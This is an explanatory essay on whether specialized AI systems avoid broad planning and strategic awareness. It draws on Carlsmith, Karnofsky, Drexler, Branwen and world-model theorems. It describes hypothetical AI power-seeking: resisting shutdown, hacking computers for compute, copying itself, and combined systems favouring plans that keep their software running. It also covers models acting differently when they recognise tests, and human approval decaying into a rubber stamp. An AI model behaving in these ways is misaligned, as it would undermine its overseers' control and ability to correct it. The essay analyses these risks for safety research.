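# Whether narrowly trained AI systems avoid broad planning and strategic awareness

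## What narrow training, planning and strategic awareness mean

Developers build a specialized, or narrow, AI system to perform a single kind of task, such as playing Go, classifying proteins or writing software. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, handle many kinds. Some researchers worry that future AI systems might try to take power from the people who run them. A common reply is that specialized systems are less likely to do this, because a system with one job has little use for far-reaching plans or an understanding of human affairs. Whether this is right depends on how the system learned its job and on what about it is narrow.

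In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Examples include money, computing resources, influence and staying switched on. A system with a flawed objective therefore has a reason to acquire power, whatever the objective is. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. But the reason can only affect behaviour if the system chooses actions by predicting their consequences, and if its model of the world is broad enough to include power.

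Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when its designers wanted town B supplied as well. This is harmful and results from a flawed objective, but it isn't power-seeking. The AI would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to calculate its routes better, or resisted the operators who came to remove it. A controller that cannot plan, or whose model of the world covers only the grid, could not reason its way to either action. Carlsmith himself claims only that highly specialized systems "may have less need" of planning and strategic awareness.

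### Planning in pursuit of objectives

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. A system has *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The set can be small, so a specialized system can qualify, even one that is better than the best humans at hacking and useless at everything else.

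A system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Such a system also has *strategic awareness* if those models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Both definitions rely on the idea of a world model, a term researchers use loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses it to mean a learned representation of aspects of an environment (its structure, its current state or how it changes) that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. The kind most useful for planning estimates *p*(next observation | history, action), the probability of each observation the system might receive next, given what has happened so far and what it does now. Zhu contrasts this with a policy, *π*(action |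 history, task), which gives the probability of each action and need not contain any prediction of the action's effects.

A system that plans with a world model generally considers several possible sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the outcome of each, and scores those outcomes against its goal. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and starts again. Developers can instead use the model as a simulator to train a policy, which then acts without looking ahead. Even without an explicit world model, a policy that works well in a complicated environment may, as Zhu points out, have had to learn a good deal about how that environment behaves.

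Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning does not depend on any one algorithm. A system's internal processes must be close enough to choosing actions by their predicted results that an observer could forecast its behaviour by assuming it chooses that way. By this standard, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is an agentic planner, and so is its successor MuZero, which learns a model of a game in order to plan its moves. Thermostats and forest fires are not agentic planners. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, is one. It executes long, flexible strategies, but it is unclear whether anything inside it represents their long-term consequences.

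Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning is broader than the word "agentic" might suggest. It can include systems that have only short-term objectives, that plan only when given a task, or that can only answer questions. A system with a narrow task may therefore still plan in this sense, and game-playing programs are evidence against the claim that specialized systems don't plan at all.

Producing a plan on request is not enough to show agentic planning. A language model given the opening words of "an excellent business plan" may well write one, but it did not necessarily choose those words as a means to some objective of its own. Carlsmith makes the same distinction in a later essay on when an AI would have reason to seek power, where he writes that a language model might be capable of certain forms of planning even though no planning process drives what it does. A high score on a test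 of plan-writing is therefore weak evidence for agentic planning. Behaviour that changes in the right way when the consequences of the available actions change would be better evidence.

In the later essay, Carlsmith also says that planning and strategic awareness are necessary but not sufficient for the standard story of power-seeking. The system must also stick to its plan long enough to execute it, and care at least a little about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. Finally, its overall incentives must favour trying to gain power. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation, but he finds the case on incentives much less clear.

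### Strategic awareness and situational awareness

Carlsmith illustrates strategic awareness with two questions that a system should be able to answer using its models, about as well as a human could. Both are in the first person. One asks what extra computing power would do for the system, and the other asks what would follow if it resisted being switched off. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and it requires the system to use these same models to make its plans.

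AlphaGo shows that a system can plan without any strategic awareness. It searches ahead through possible moves, but its models cover only the Go board and don't represent electricity, money or its engineers. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also lack strategic awareness, because they seem to combine route-finding on a rather limited map with short-term predictions of what other road users will do, although he says he hasn't investigated this.

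Strategic awareness without planning is impossible on Carlsmith's definition, because only a planner can be strategically aware. But a system that doesn't plan can still have the knowledge that strategic awareness would draw on. A language model might hold detailed information about data centres, company hierarchies and the ways in which people switch off software, and never use any of it to choose an action. Carlsmith makes a similar point about systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Even if their models of the world were sophisticated enough, they would have to plan with those models to count as strategically aware. A specialized system could therefore acquire broad knowledge and the habit of planning at different stages of its training, and a developer who checks for only one of them may miss the risk.

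*Situational awareness*, which is easily confused with strategic awareness, is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as that it is an AI or that it is currently in training. One part of it, evaluation awareness, is the ability to recognize a test. Some current models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

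A model could recognize a test from the artificial style of its questions, with no idea of what more computing power would do for it. It could also understand very well how people gain power over one another without representing itself as a participant. Still, situational and strategic awareness overlap. Carlsmith's question about being turned off is in the first person, and a system could hardly answer it for itself without some notion that people can turn it off. Evidence of situational awareness in a narrowly trained model is therefore evidence of one part of strategic awareness, but it doesn't show whether the model knows about power or plans with what it knows.

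### Two ways to build a specialized system

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across text on the scale of the internet. Developers need not aim to teach the model how the world works, but the text describes many events, actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that a network may come to represent these implicitly as it learns to predict the text. Zhu also cautions that a plausible continuation is not the same as an accurate forecast, especially for unfamiliar actions or over long interactions.

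*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller and usually narrower set of data, often examples of the behaviour the developers want. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Some RL methods learn a world model along the way, while others learn only a policy. Developers of general models now rely heavily on both methods in what they call post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report finds that capability improvements increasingly come from refining models for specific tasks after their initial training.

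A developer can build a specialized system in two ways. One is to train from scratch, starting from random weights and using data from only the one domain. MuZero was trained this way, and everything in its network derives from the games it played. The other is to start from a general pretrained model and train it further on the task. Developers also use this second method outside language. Zhu describes robot controllers, including RT-2 and OpenVLA, whose developers took models pretrained on large collections of images and text and adapted them with recorded demonstrations of robots at work. The pretrained knowledge helps these robots handle objects and instructions that were not in the demonstrations. A robot arm that only moves objects around a table may therefore run on a network that learned from a large share of the public internet.

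### Four things that can be narrow

Carlsmith objects in a footnote that the usual contrast between "narrow AI" and artificial general intelligence conflates a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. It helps to distinguish further between four things that can be narrow. The *training data* can be narrow, as when a program is trained only on Go positions. The *training objective* can be narrow, if training rewards only success at one kind of task. The *resulting abilities* can be narrow, if the finished system is incompetent at everything outside its job. The *inputs in use* can be narrow, if the system encounters only one kind of situation after release. Developers choose the data and the objective and partly control the inputs, but they have to test the system to find out its abilities.

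A Go program trained from scratch is narrow in all four ways, and perhaps for that reason it is a poor guide to systems built by the other method. Composer 2 is more typical of specialized systems in 2026. Its maker, the coding-software company Cursor, calls it a specialized model for software engineering. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started with Kimi K2.5, a general language model with about a trillion parameters, rather than with random weights. They continued its pretraining on a large mix of data dominated by code, then applied RL on a large set of coding tasks, in environments that imitate real sessions with Cursor's product.

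So the data that Cursor added were narrow, but the weights as a whole came from very broad data. The objective was also narrow, though less so than it sounds. Cursor rewarded code that was correct, succinct and in line with good engineering practice, and added rewards for coding style and communication and penalties for wasted effort. Other developers have used narrower objectives. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a training stage for a general Nvidia model in which the system receives a code repository with a reported problem, works on it inside an isolated container, and submits a change. Automated tests on the change determine the reward, which has only two possible values. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme for a coding model, with a reward for completing the task at the end of many steps and small penalties for malformed tool calls along the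 way.

Such an objective concerns only software, but it does little to prevent planning. The reward arrives after a long series of actions and reinforces whatever produced the result, which may include thinking several steps ahead. Carlsmith suspected in 2021 that RL on tasks with many sequential steps would by default give systems objectives that reach beyond the immediate future. Cursor advertises Composer 2's "strong long-term planning", but the phrase describes performance on coding work, which doesn't establish that the model does agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense.

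Composer 2 is used for a broader range of work than its label suggests. It can edit files, run commands on a computer and search the web, and people also ask it to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs. Cursor's internal benchmark, which its engineers drew from their own working sessions, suggests how loosely users specify what they want. Its median task description is 390 characters long, and its median solution changes 181 lines of code. For the public benchmarks it is compared with, the median description is 1,185 to 3,055 characters long and the median solution changes 7 to 10 lines. In one task, the model receives a terse complaint that a process reports failure after its retries had succeeded. It has to read production logs full of irrelevant warnings and trace the fault to a bug in a separate tool that translates the code. This requires some idea of what the user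 meant and how the surrounding systems work, as well as a model of the program itself.

Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public tests of work with code and command lines. These scores put it close to the best systems of early 2026 at the coding work it was trained for. They cannot show how much of Kimi K2.5's knowledge of companies, governments and computer networks remained after the extra training, or how well Composer 2 would answer Carlsmith's two questions.

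## The case for specialized systems and the replies to it

Some writers think society can have very capable AI without power-seeking agents. One proposal limits what software does with a plan it has made, and another limits the task that developers optimize each system for. Neither requires the system to be ignorant of the world, so the fact that developers built a coding model from a general language model doesn't refute them.

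### Software that only advises

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to build superhuman AI with "friendly" goals. He accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent, in a section that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

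Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can take the route, change the settings or ignore it. In his account, a tool calculates which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D, and then explains the calculation to the user, including other actions that scored well. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes A. If programmers can separate calculating the best action from executing it, they can choose which kind of system to have. IBM's quiz program Watson answered aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

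The tool Karnofsky described need not be specialized. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a tool of that kind might contain a great deal of knowledge about power. It would also do much of the planning, since planning largely consists of finding the action with the best predicted result, but it would not carry out the plan.

Critics had told him that a tool must gather data, which is already a way of acting. He answered that a tool can treat its data as fixed and print a recommendation to collect more, and that users could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience had shown them to be harmless. Others had told him that rival teams would build agents anyway to gain power. He replied that a team so reckless wouldn't use the institute's safety theory either, and that the right response would be security measures against such teams. This is more of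 a concession than a rebuttal, because he allows that teams building agents may get ahead of those building tools.

Karnofsky also thought people should expect AGI to be a tool by default, because practically all software at the time could run as one. A forum post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, treats this as a forecast to check. It also summarizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply for the institute, which was that tool AI is not trivial to build and not obviously how AGI should or will be developed. The forecast has done badly in coding, because systems like Composer 2 run commands themselves.

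A developer can still make such a model stop and ask before each command. But Karnofsky promised a readable list of options and their scores, which would be better than a pause. His promise rested on an intuition, which he said he did not hold with much confidence, that intelligence involves separate steps of considering actions and scoring them. A neural network trained as a policy can output an action without producing such a list.

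### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Drexler imagines a growing collection of such systems that together can do whatever an AGI could do. The collection is general because some of its systems develop new ones to provide new services on demand, so no single system needs to be general.

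He bases this argument on what people want from AI, such as driving cars, proving theorems or designing spacecraft. None of these jobs requires every competence. Meeting demand for new services requires the ability to develop AI, but AI development is a set of loosely connected technical tasks that different specialized systems can do. He concludes that an all-purpose agent that improves itself would be harder to build and riskier, and would give clients nothing they couldn't already get.

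Drexler thinks that, for any bounded task, optimizing a system harder makes it less dangerous, though many people assume the opposite. Effective optimization cuts the resources a system uses for modelling and search that don't serve the task, so its components have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This works only if planning about people doesn't help with the task. If predicting how a customer or a rival will react improves the score, strong optimization will keep that ability or create it. Cursor penalized Composer 2 for wasted effort on coding tasks, much as Drexler would recommend, but thinking many steps ahead may be useful for those tasks.

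Drexler's favourite example is machine translation. Google trained one network of 278 million parameters on 12 language pairs, and it came reasonably close to the best systems for single pairs. The network encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, which suggests that it represented meaning largely independently of any particular language. Drexler expects translators to improve further if they also know psychology, history and chemistry, but this knowledge would not broaden their task beyond taking in text and producing a translation. He would give a specialized system much of the knowledge that strategic awareness would draw on, and relies on a narrow objective and short episodes to keep the system from planning with it.

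Drexler acknowledges that it is an open question how many tasks resemble translation, and that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraint. He also expects people to want some systems that plan and act in the world, and thinks that someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. He claims only that nobody *needs* such agents.

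### Less likely, or less dangerous

One of Carlsmith's two claims about specialization concerns how likely AI systems are to plan and be strategically aware. In his section on incentives, he asks whether anyone will have reason to build systems with these properties. Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting human responses don't seem to require either property, at least at the levels of performance he knew in 2021, and he allows that most valuable tasks may be similar. He adds that highly specialized systems may need both properties less.

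Carlsmith makes his other claim later, when he discusses how to control an AI's capabilities. He assumes that the system already plans and understands power, and asks how much harm it could do. A system that excels at one kind of scientific research but is poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy seems to him much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. He thinks less capable systems are also easier to predict and correct, and have more reason to cooperate with people because they are worse at getting and keeping power.

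Evidence about one of these claims may be irrelevant to the other. If a protein classifier planned using a detailed model of its own shutdown, that would count against the claim about likelihood, but the classifier might still be unable to hurt anybody. A hacking program with no model of people at all could do great damage.

The claim that specialized systems are less dangerous is more reassuring for some specialties than for others. Carlsmith notes that an AI system expert at hacking could copy itself from computer to computer, one expert at science could design a virus, and one expert at manipulation could swing an election. Software engineering is close to hacking, so a system like Composer 2 may have a narrow training objective and still have much of what a hacker needs.

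Customers may also prefer general systems to specialized ones. Carlsmith points out that people carry iPhones even though the built-in camera and flashlight are worse than the best separate ones. A general system can adapt when a factory changes its product, and one personal assistant is easier to deal with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel.

### Why agents might win anyway

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply to Karnofsky. Its economic argument is that customers want to reach their destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Branwen's more original argument is that a system that can choose its own actions will also be better at answering questions, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult.

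Active learning, in which a system selects the examples to be labelled, shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a program has to find the cut-off between two classes of points on a line to within *ε*. If the points are chosen at random, it needs on the order of 1/*ε* labels. If it can repeatedly request the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval, it needs on the order of log(1/*ε*). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand. Branwen also mentions AlphaGo, which first learned by predicting human players' moves and became superhuman only after it began to play against itself.

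Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act and simply report its answer, and that sometimes the agent will do better. He states that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The weak point in Branwen's argument is its broad use of "action". His list of useful actions includes concentrating on one part of an image, picking the next batch of training data and setting a learning rate. A program can do all of this with no model of anything beyond images or its own training run. His examples support the view that choosing actions helps at every level of a system, but they don't show that planning with a model of human institutions also helps, which depends on the task.

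Carlsmith expects three pressures towards planning and strategic awareness, and puts the most weight on their usefulness for many tasks. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a campaign all involve choosing actions for their results in complicated and unfamiliar circumstances, and it helps to understand the other people involved. This also applies to systems that only give advice. A good forecaster, for example, may have to plan which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

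However, Carlsmith warns against relying on arguments of the form "humans do X with ability Y, so an AI that does X will need Y", which he thinks have a poor record. Besides AlphaStar and self-driving cars, he cites writing complex code. One might have expected this to require high-level planning, but when he wrote, it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 did any. His warning weakens arguments that a task *requires* planning, but a system that can do the task without planning may still be able to plan.

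The second pressure comes from the available techniques. Carlsmith compares this to a demand for tables. If the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, people will end up with flammable tables, even though nobody asked for flammability. Likewise, the cheapest way to get a specialized system may be to train a system with broad knowledge and then adapt it.

Here he draws on Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who contrasts two ways of making a system good at a task. In the task-based approach, developers train it on that task, as they did with programs for Go and StarCraft. In the generalization-based approach, they train it on other tasks with plentiful data, and it applies what it has learned to the new one. Ngo treats these as ends of a spectrum. He expects the task-based approach to handle many tasks where data are abundant, perhaps including most of the work in medicine and law.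 But a chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the rivals, the government and the decade, there are few executives to learn from, and reinforcement learning has often needed billions of training steps for much simpler tasks. Ngo concludes that the generalization-based approach will produce an AI chief executive first. If he is right, the most influential specialized systems are also the most likely to start out as general ones.

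The third pressure is that planning could appear as a byproduct. Carlsmith suggests that if developers optimize a system hard enough for something like predicting text, it may start making and executing plans internally without their noticing. Branwen says he found the idea of dangerous planning inside a tool mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only to predict text. But such imitation, like a business plan written on request, is only weak evidence of agentic planning.

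### A company strategy made by several systems

Even if no specialized system plans on its own, a combination of them might. Carlsmith illustrates this with a firm that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts what a plan would do to the firm's long-term earnings. Another writes plans that the predictor rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to further systems.

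Write *E*(*p*) for the earnings that the predictor expects from plan *p*, and *J*(*p*) for the probability that the judges would approve of it. The combination then carries out

*p*\* = the plan with the highest *E*(*p*), among those with *J*(*p*) above some threshold.

Together, these four programs make up the agent from Karnofsky's essay. The predictor models the world, the plan-writer and the predictor choose the plan between them, and the divider starts the execution. On their own, the predictor and the checker only answer questions, and the divider splits up plans whether they are good or bad. None of the programs needs to have the goal of raising earnings, but together they make and execute plans to raise them. Carlsmith stresses that this is no accident, since someone designed the combination to plan.

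The plan-writer is a borderline case, because whether any part of the system plans depends on where one draws the line around a part. If the writer revises a plan until its score is high, the writer and predictor together are already choosing by predicted results. If it produces a hundred drafts at once and a separate program ranks them, the writer itself chooses nothing.

In this example, strategic awareness would come from the predictor. A firm's earnings depend on whether it buys up a supplier, wins over a regulator or makes it hard for customers to leave, so a predictor that ignored such things would predict poorly. The combined system can therefore favour plans that gain power, even though no component has power as an objective. If a plan works better when the planning software stays switched on, a version of the plan that protects the software will also score higher. Ngo's point about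 scarce data applies to the predictor too. There are few long corporate histories to train on, so developers would probably build it from a general model.

Drexler accepts that some configurations of specialized components could behave in unexpected and harmful ways. He thinks developers can learn which designs to avoid, and that this is easier than controlling an agent that modifies itself, though he calls for further study of the conditions. As safeguards, he proposes using several proposers and several critics, giving them different training and information, and having them keep no memory between problems. A misleading plan would then have to get past every critic, and the critics would have little opportunity to collude.

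In the firm, this would mean replacing the single checker with several that work by different methods. That should help against a component that misleads the others, but it would do less about a flaw in the objective itself. If long-term earnings are a poor guide to what the owners or the public want, the chosen plan will still be bad even when every component does its job without misleading the others.

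### What a human in the loop changes

A person could take over any of the four jobs. If a manager reads the chosen plan and decides whether the divider gets to see it, the combination becomes a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Carlsmith regards this as an advantage of building systems from parts. In a footnote, though, he adds that if the person's contribution doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a human or an AI supplies it. This would apply to a manager who approves every plan.

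Branwen gives reasons to expect approval to become a formality. A tool's summary may omit a drawback that people would care about or present the plan in the most attractive light, and users check a tool less once they trust it. One commenter on the repost of Karnofsky's objection imagines a user who asks a tool for peace on earth and presses Enter to accept its plan. Two years later, humanity appears to be gone.

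Human steps also cost time, and Amdahl's law, a standard rule about speeding up processes, shows how much. If the human step takes a share *h* of the total time and the other steps become *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. Branwen's example is a trading program in which a human overseer causes half the delay. However good the program gets, it will never run more than twice as fast. The cost also grows as machines improve. Suppose a planning cycle takes nine hours of computation and one hour of human review. Removing the review saves a tenth of the time. Once the computation takes only one hour, removing the review saves half.

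People can also become a source of errors. In advanced chess, where human players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

Drexler replies that these pressures apply to tactical decisions. In markets and on battlefields, a fast reaction can be worth the risk of handing over control. For strategic decisions, the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get, so they have little incentive to hand over the decision. Amdahl's law supports him here, because removing a short step from a long process saves little time. A board that takes a week to review a five-year plan lengthens the cycle by less than half a percent.

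The same arithmetic is much less favourable at lower levels. The divider might hand out hundreds of sub-tasks a day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon cause most of the delay. A firm could easily keep people in charge of the strategy and let the execution run unattended. Their control would then depend on how much the plan leaves open. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that efficiency will push towards increasingly complete automation, and the pressure looks strongest at this lower level.

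### Which claims evidence could settle

Some of these claims are matters of definition. Carlsmith's definition of planning implies that a combination of non-planners can plan, and Branwen's trivial proof follows from its assumptions. The claims in the table are empirical.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Most valuable tasks need neither planning nor strategic awareness (Drexler and, as a possibility, Carlsmith) | Whether systems that don't plan can match planners on long, unfamiliar tasks, given similar data and computing power |
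| Strong optimization for a bounded task removes modelling that doesn't serve it (Drexler) | Measurements of off-task knowledge and planning in one network as its task training continues |
| Specialized systems are less likely to plan or be strategically aware (Carlsmith) | Comparisons of specialized and general systems with equal skill at the task, done separately for systems trained from scratch and systems built on general models |
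| A specialized system that has both properties is less dangerous (Carlsmith) | Tests of how far an expert in one field can get in others, including by using outside software or people |
| Agents outcompete tools (Branwen) | What customers buy, and how speed and error rates change when developers remove approval steps |
| Tasks with little data require general training first (Ngo) | Whether anyone gets good performance on such tasks from narrow data alone |

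Testing the parts of a combined system one by one is not enough. An experimenter could build the firm from Carlsmith's example, change the consequences of one available action, and see whether the chosen plan changes accordingly. To find out what the human step contributes, the experimenter could mix harmful plans with good ones and count how many harmful ones the reviewer stops, first with a day to review each plan and then with only a few minutes.

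## How much of a world model a task requires

Whether most valuable tasks can be done without planning and strategic awareness depends partly on how much of its environment a system must model to perform well. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems that set a minimum for this, although a system may model far more than its task requires.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, with no internal model of its surroundings, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this approach has a limit. An agent that can achieve a wide range of many-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves, whether or not anyone designed it to.

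### Goals, agents and failure rates

The environment in the theorem has finite sets of states and actions. Each possible transition has a probability *P*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent always sees the current state, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model in this setting is an estimate of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

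A simple goal is to reach a state or perform an action now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues chain simple goals into sequences and call the number of sub-goals the depth, *n*. They also allow either-or goals. In their example, a maintenance robot can repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to fail and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

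An agent is anything that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The theorem assumes nothing about how it works or how it learned, only that it is competent. For every goal of depth *n* or less,

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − *δ*) × probability that the best possible agent succeeds.

If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

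### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose an experimenter wants to find *P* for one transition and can only watch what the agent does. She gives it a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can take action *a* and then succeed at most *k* times in ten attempts at the transition, or take a different action, *b*, and then succeed more than *k* times in ten attempts. The first action commits the agent to one option, so it works like a bet on which is more likely.

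If *P* is 0.3, the probability of more than two successes in ten is 0.62, so the best possible agent starts with *b* when *k* is 2. The probability of more than three is 0.35, so it starts with *a* when *k* is 3. The experimenter raises *k* from zero, sees the agent switch when *k* reaches 3, and concludes that *P* is near 0.3. She can repeat this for every transition to build a model of the whole environment without looking inside the agent. If *δ* is above zero, the agent may sometimes bet on the less likely outcome, which makes the switching point less precise.

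Each attempt consists of two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

| *P* | *δ* | Depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.1 |
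| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 19,801 | 0.001 |

At depth 3 the agent gets only one attempt, so its choice shows only whether success is more likely than failure. At depth 51 the error is at most 0.1. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have learned an equally accurate model if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 501.

For a transition with a probability of 0.01, an error of 0.02 is twice the probability. The outcome never occurs in 78% of runs of 25 attempts, so an agent that treated it as impossible would place the same bets as one that knew the true figure. Competent agents therefore need not learn about rare outcomes unless their goals are extremely long or their success rates very high. However, "rare" here means that the outcome seldom follows the action, not that the agent seldom takes the action. An agent might almost never use the command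 that shuts down a server, but the command nearly always works, so *P* is close to 1 and the outcome is not rare in this sense.

### Immediate goals

The bound gives no information for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that no better bound is possible for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to produce each result, without knowing how likely. If all the actions have identical effects, any choice is optimal and the agent's behaviour is compatible with every value of *P* from 0 to 1.

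A protein classifier outputs a label, receives a score and moves on to the next protein. It may have learned a lot about how proteins behave, but its task doesn't require a model of the consequences of its actions. This supports Carlsmith's impression that classifying proteins requires no planning.

### An experiment with a known answer

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and gave them goals of depth 10 to 600. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and above. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 with longer goals, presumably because these agents had never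 acquired the knowledge that the experimenters were trying to extract.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. However, all of these agents were built to estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. The method had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model that an agent is known to have. The experiment isn't evidence that agents designed without a model develop one, and only the theorem supports that claim here.

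### Agents that randomize or see only part of the environment

The 2025 proof assumes an agent that never randomizes and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomize, *δ* must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two ways of satisfying an either-or goal does at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet its choices contain no information about the environment.

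Cifuentes also shows that even less general agents must have a world model. The original proof uses either-or goals with a separate alternative for every order in which successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives, such as one success or several failures in a row. If *P* is 0.2, an optimal agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success (0.21 against 0.20), but one success to eight failures in a row (0.20 against 0.17). These two choices alone show that *P* is between about 0.19 and 0.20. As the goals get longer, the error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, which is faster than the 1/√*n* of the bound in the table.

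The result for agents that can't see the true state is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to that state, so an agent could achieve one without noticing. Because there is no penalty for delay, an agent can also complete the goals by moving at random, and it needs its knowledge only for the opening bet. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals referred only to its own observations might not need to know the underlying probabilities. If every state looked the same, for example, the best policy wouldn't depend on those probabilities.

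### One goal instead of many

A system with a narrow training objective doesn't have to pursue every goal an experimenter might propose. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much the best policy for a single reward function reveals about its environment. The calculation assumes an observer who initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. With *S* states and *A* actions, there are *A* to the power *S* policies that assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues prove that each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is best gives the observer *S* log₂ *A* bits of information. The amount is the same for any reward function that rewards some states more than others.

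In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy contains about 46 bits of information about the environment. A full model of that environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy contains, on average, about a fortieth of a bit about each. An agent with one goal can therefore act optimally with very little information about its environment. The calculation covers only agents that are exactly optimal, have no memory and never randomize, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much less an imperfect agent needs.

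Most specialized systems have more than one goal but can't achieve every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that we should expect this. They prove that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent that acts only on its goal and the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. They then consider one transition at a time, constructing goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. Competence at those goals guarantees an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, but nothing about the rest of the environment.

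Lu and colleagues give the example of agents that run errands on websites, where success often depends on a single step, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting the checkout form. An agent can understand these steps and be wrong about everything else. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that an agent competent at a limited set of purposes encodes a partial model covering the actions those purposes involve. One weakness of Lu and colleagues' proposed procedure is that it takes the true probability as an input, so an examiner can use it to check whether an agent knows something the examiner already knows, but not to find out what else the agent knows.

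### Tasks whose circumstances change

The theorems above assume that the environment's probabilities stay the same. Users usually want a system that keeps working when circumstances change, which requires the system to know more. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) studies single decisions that don't affect the thing being judged, such as diagnoses.

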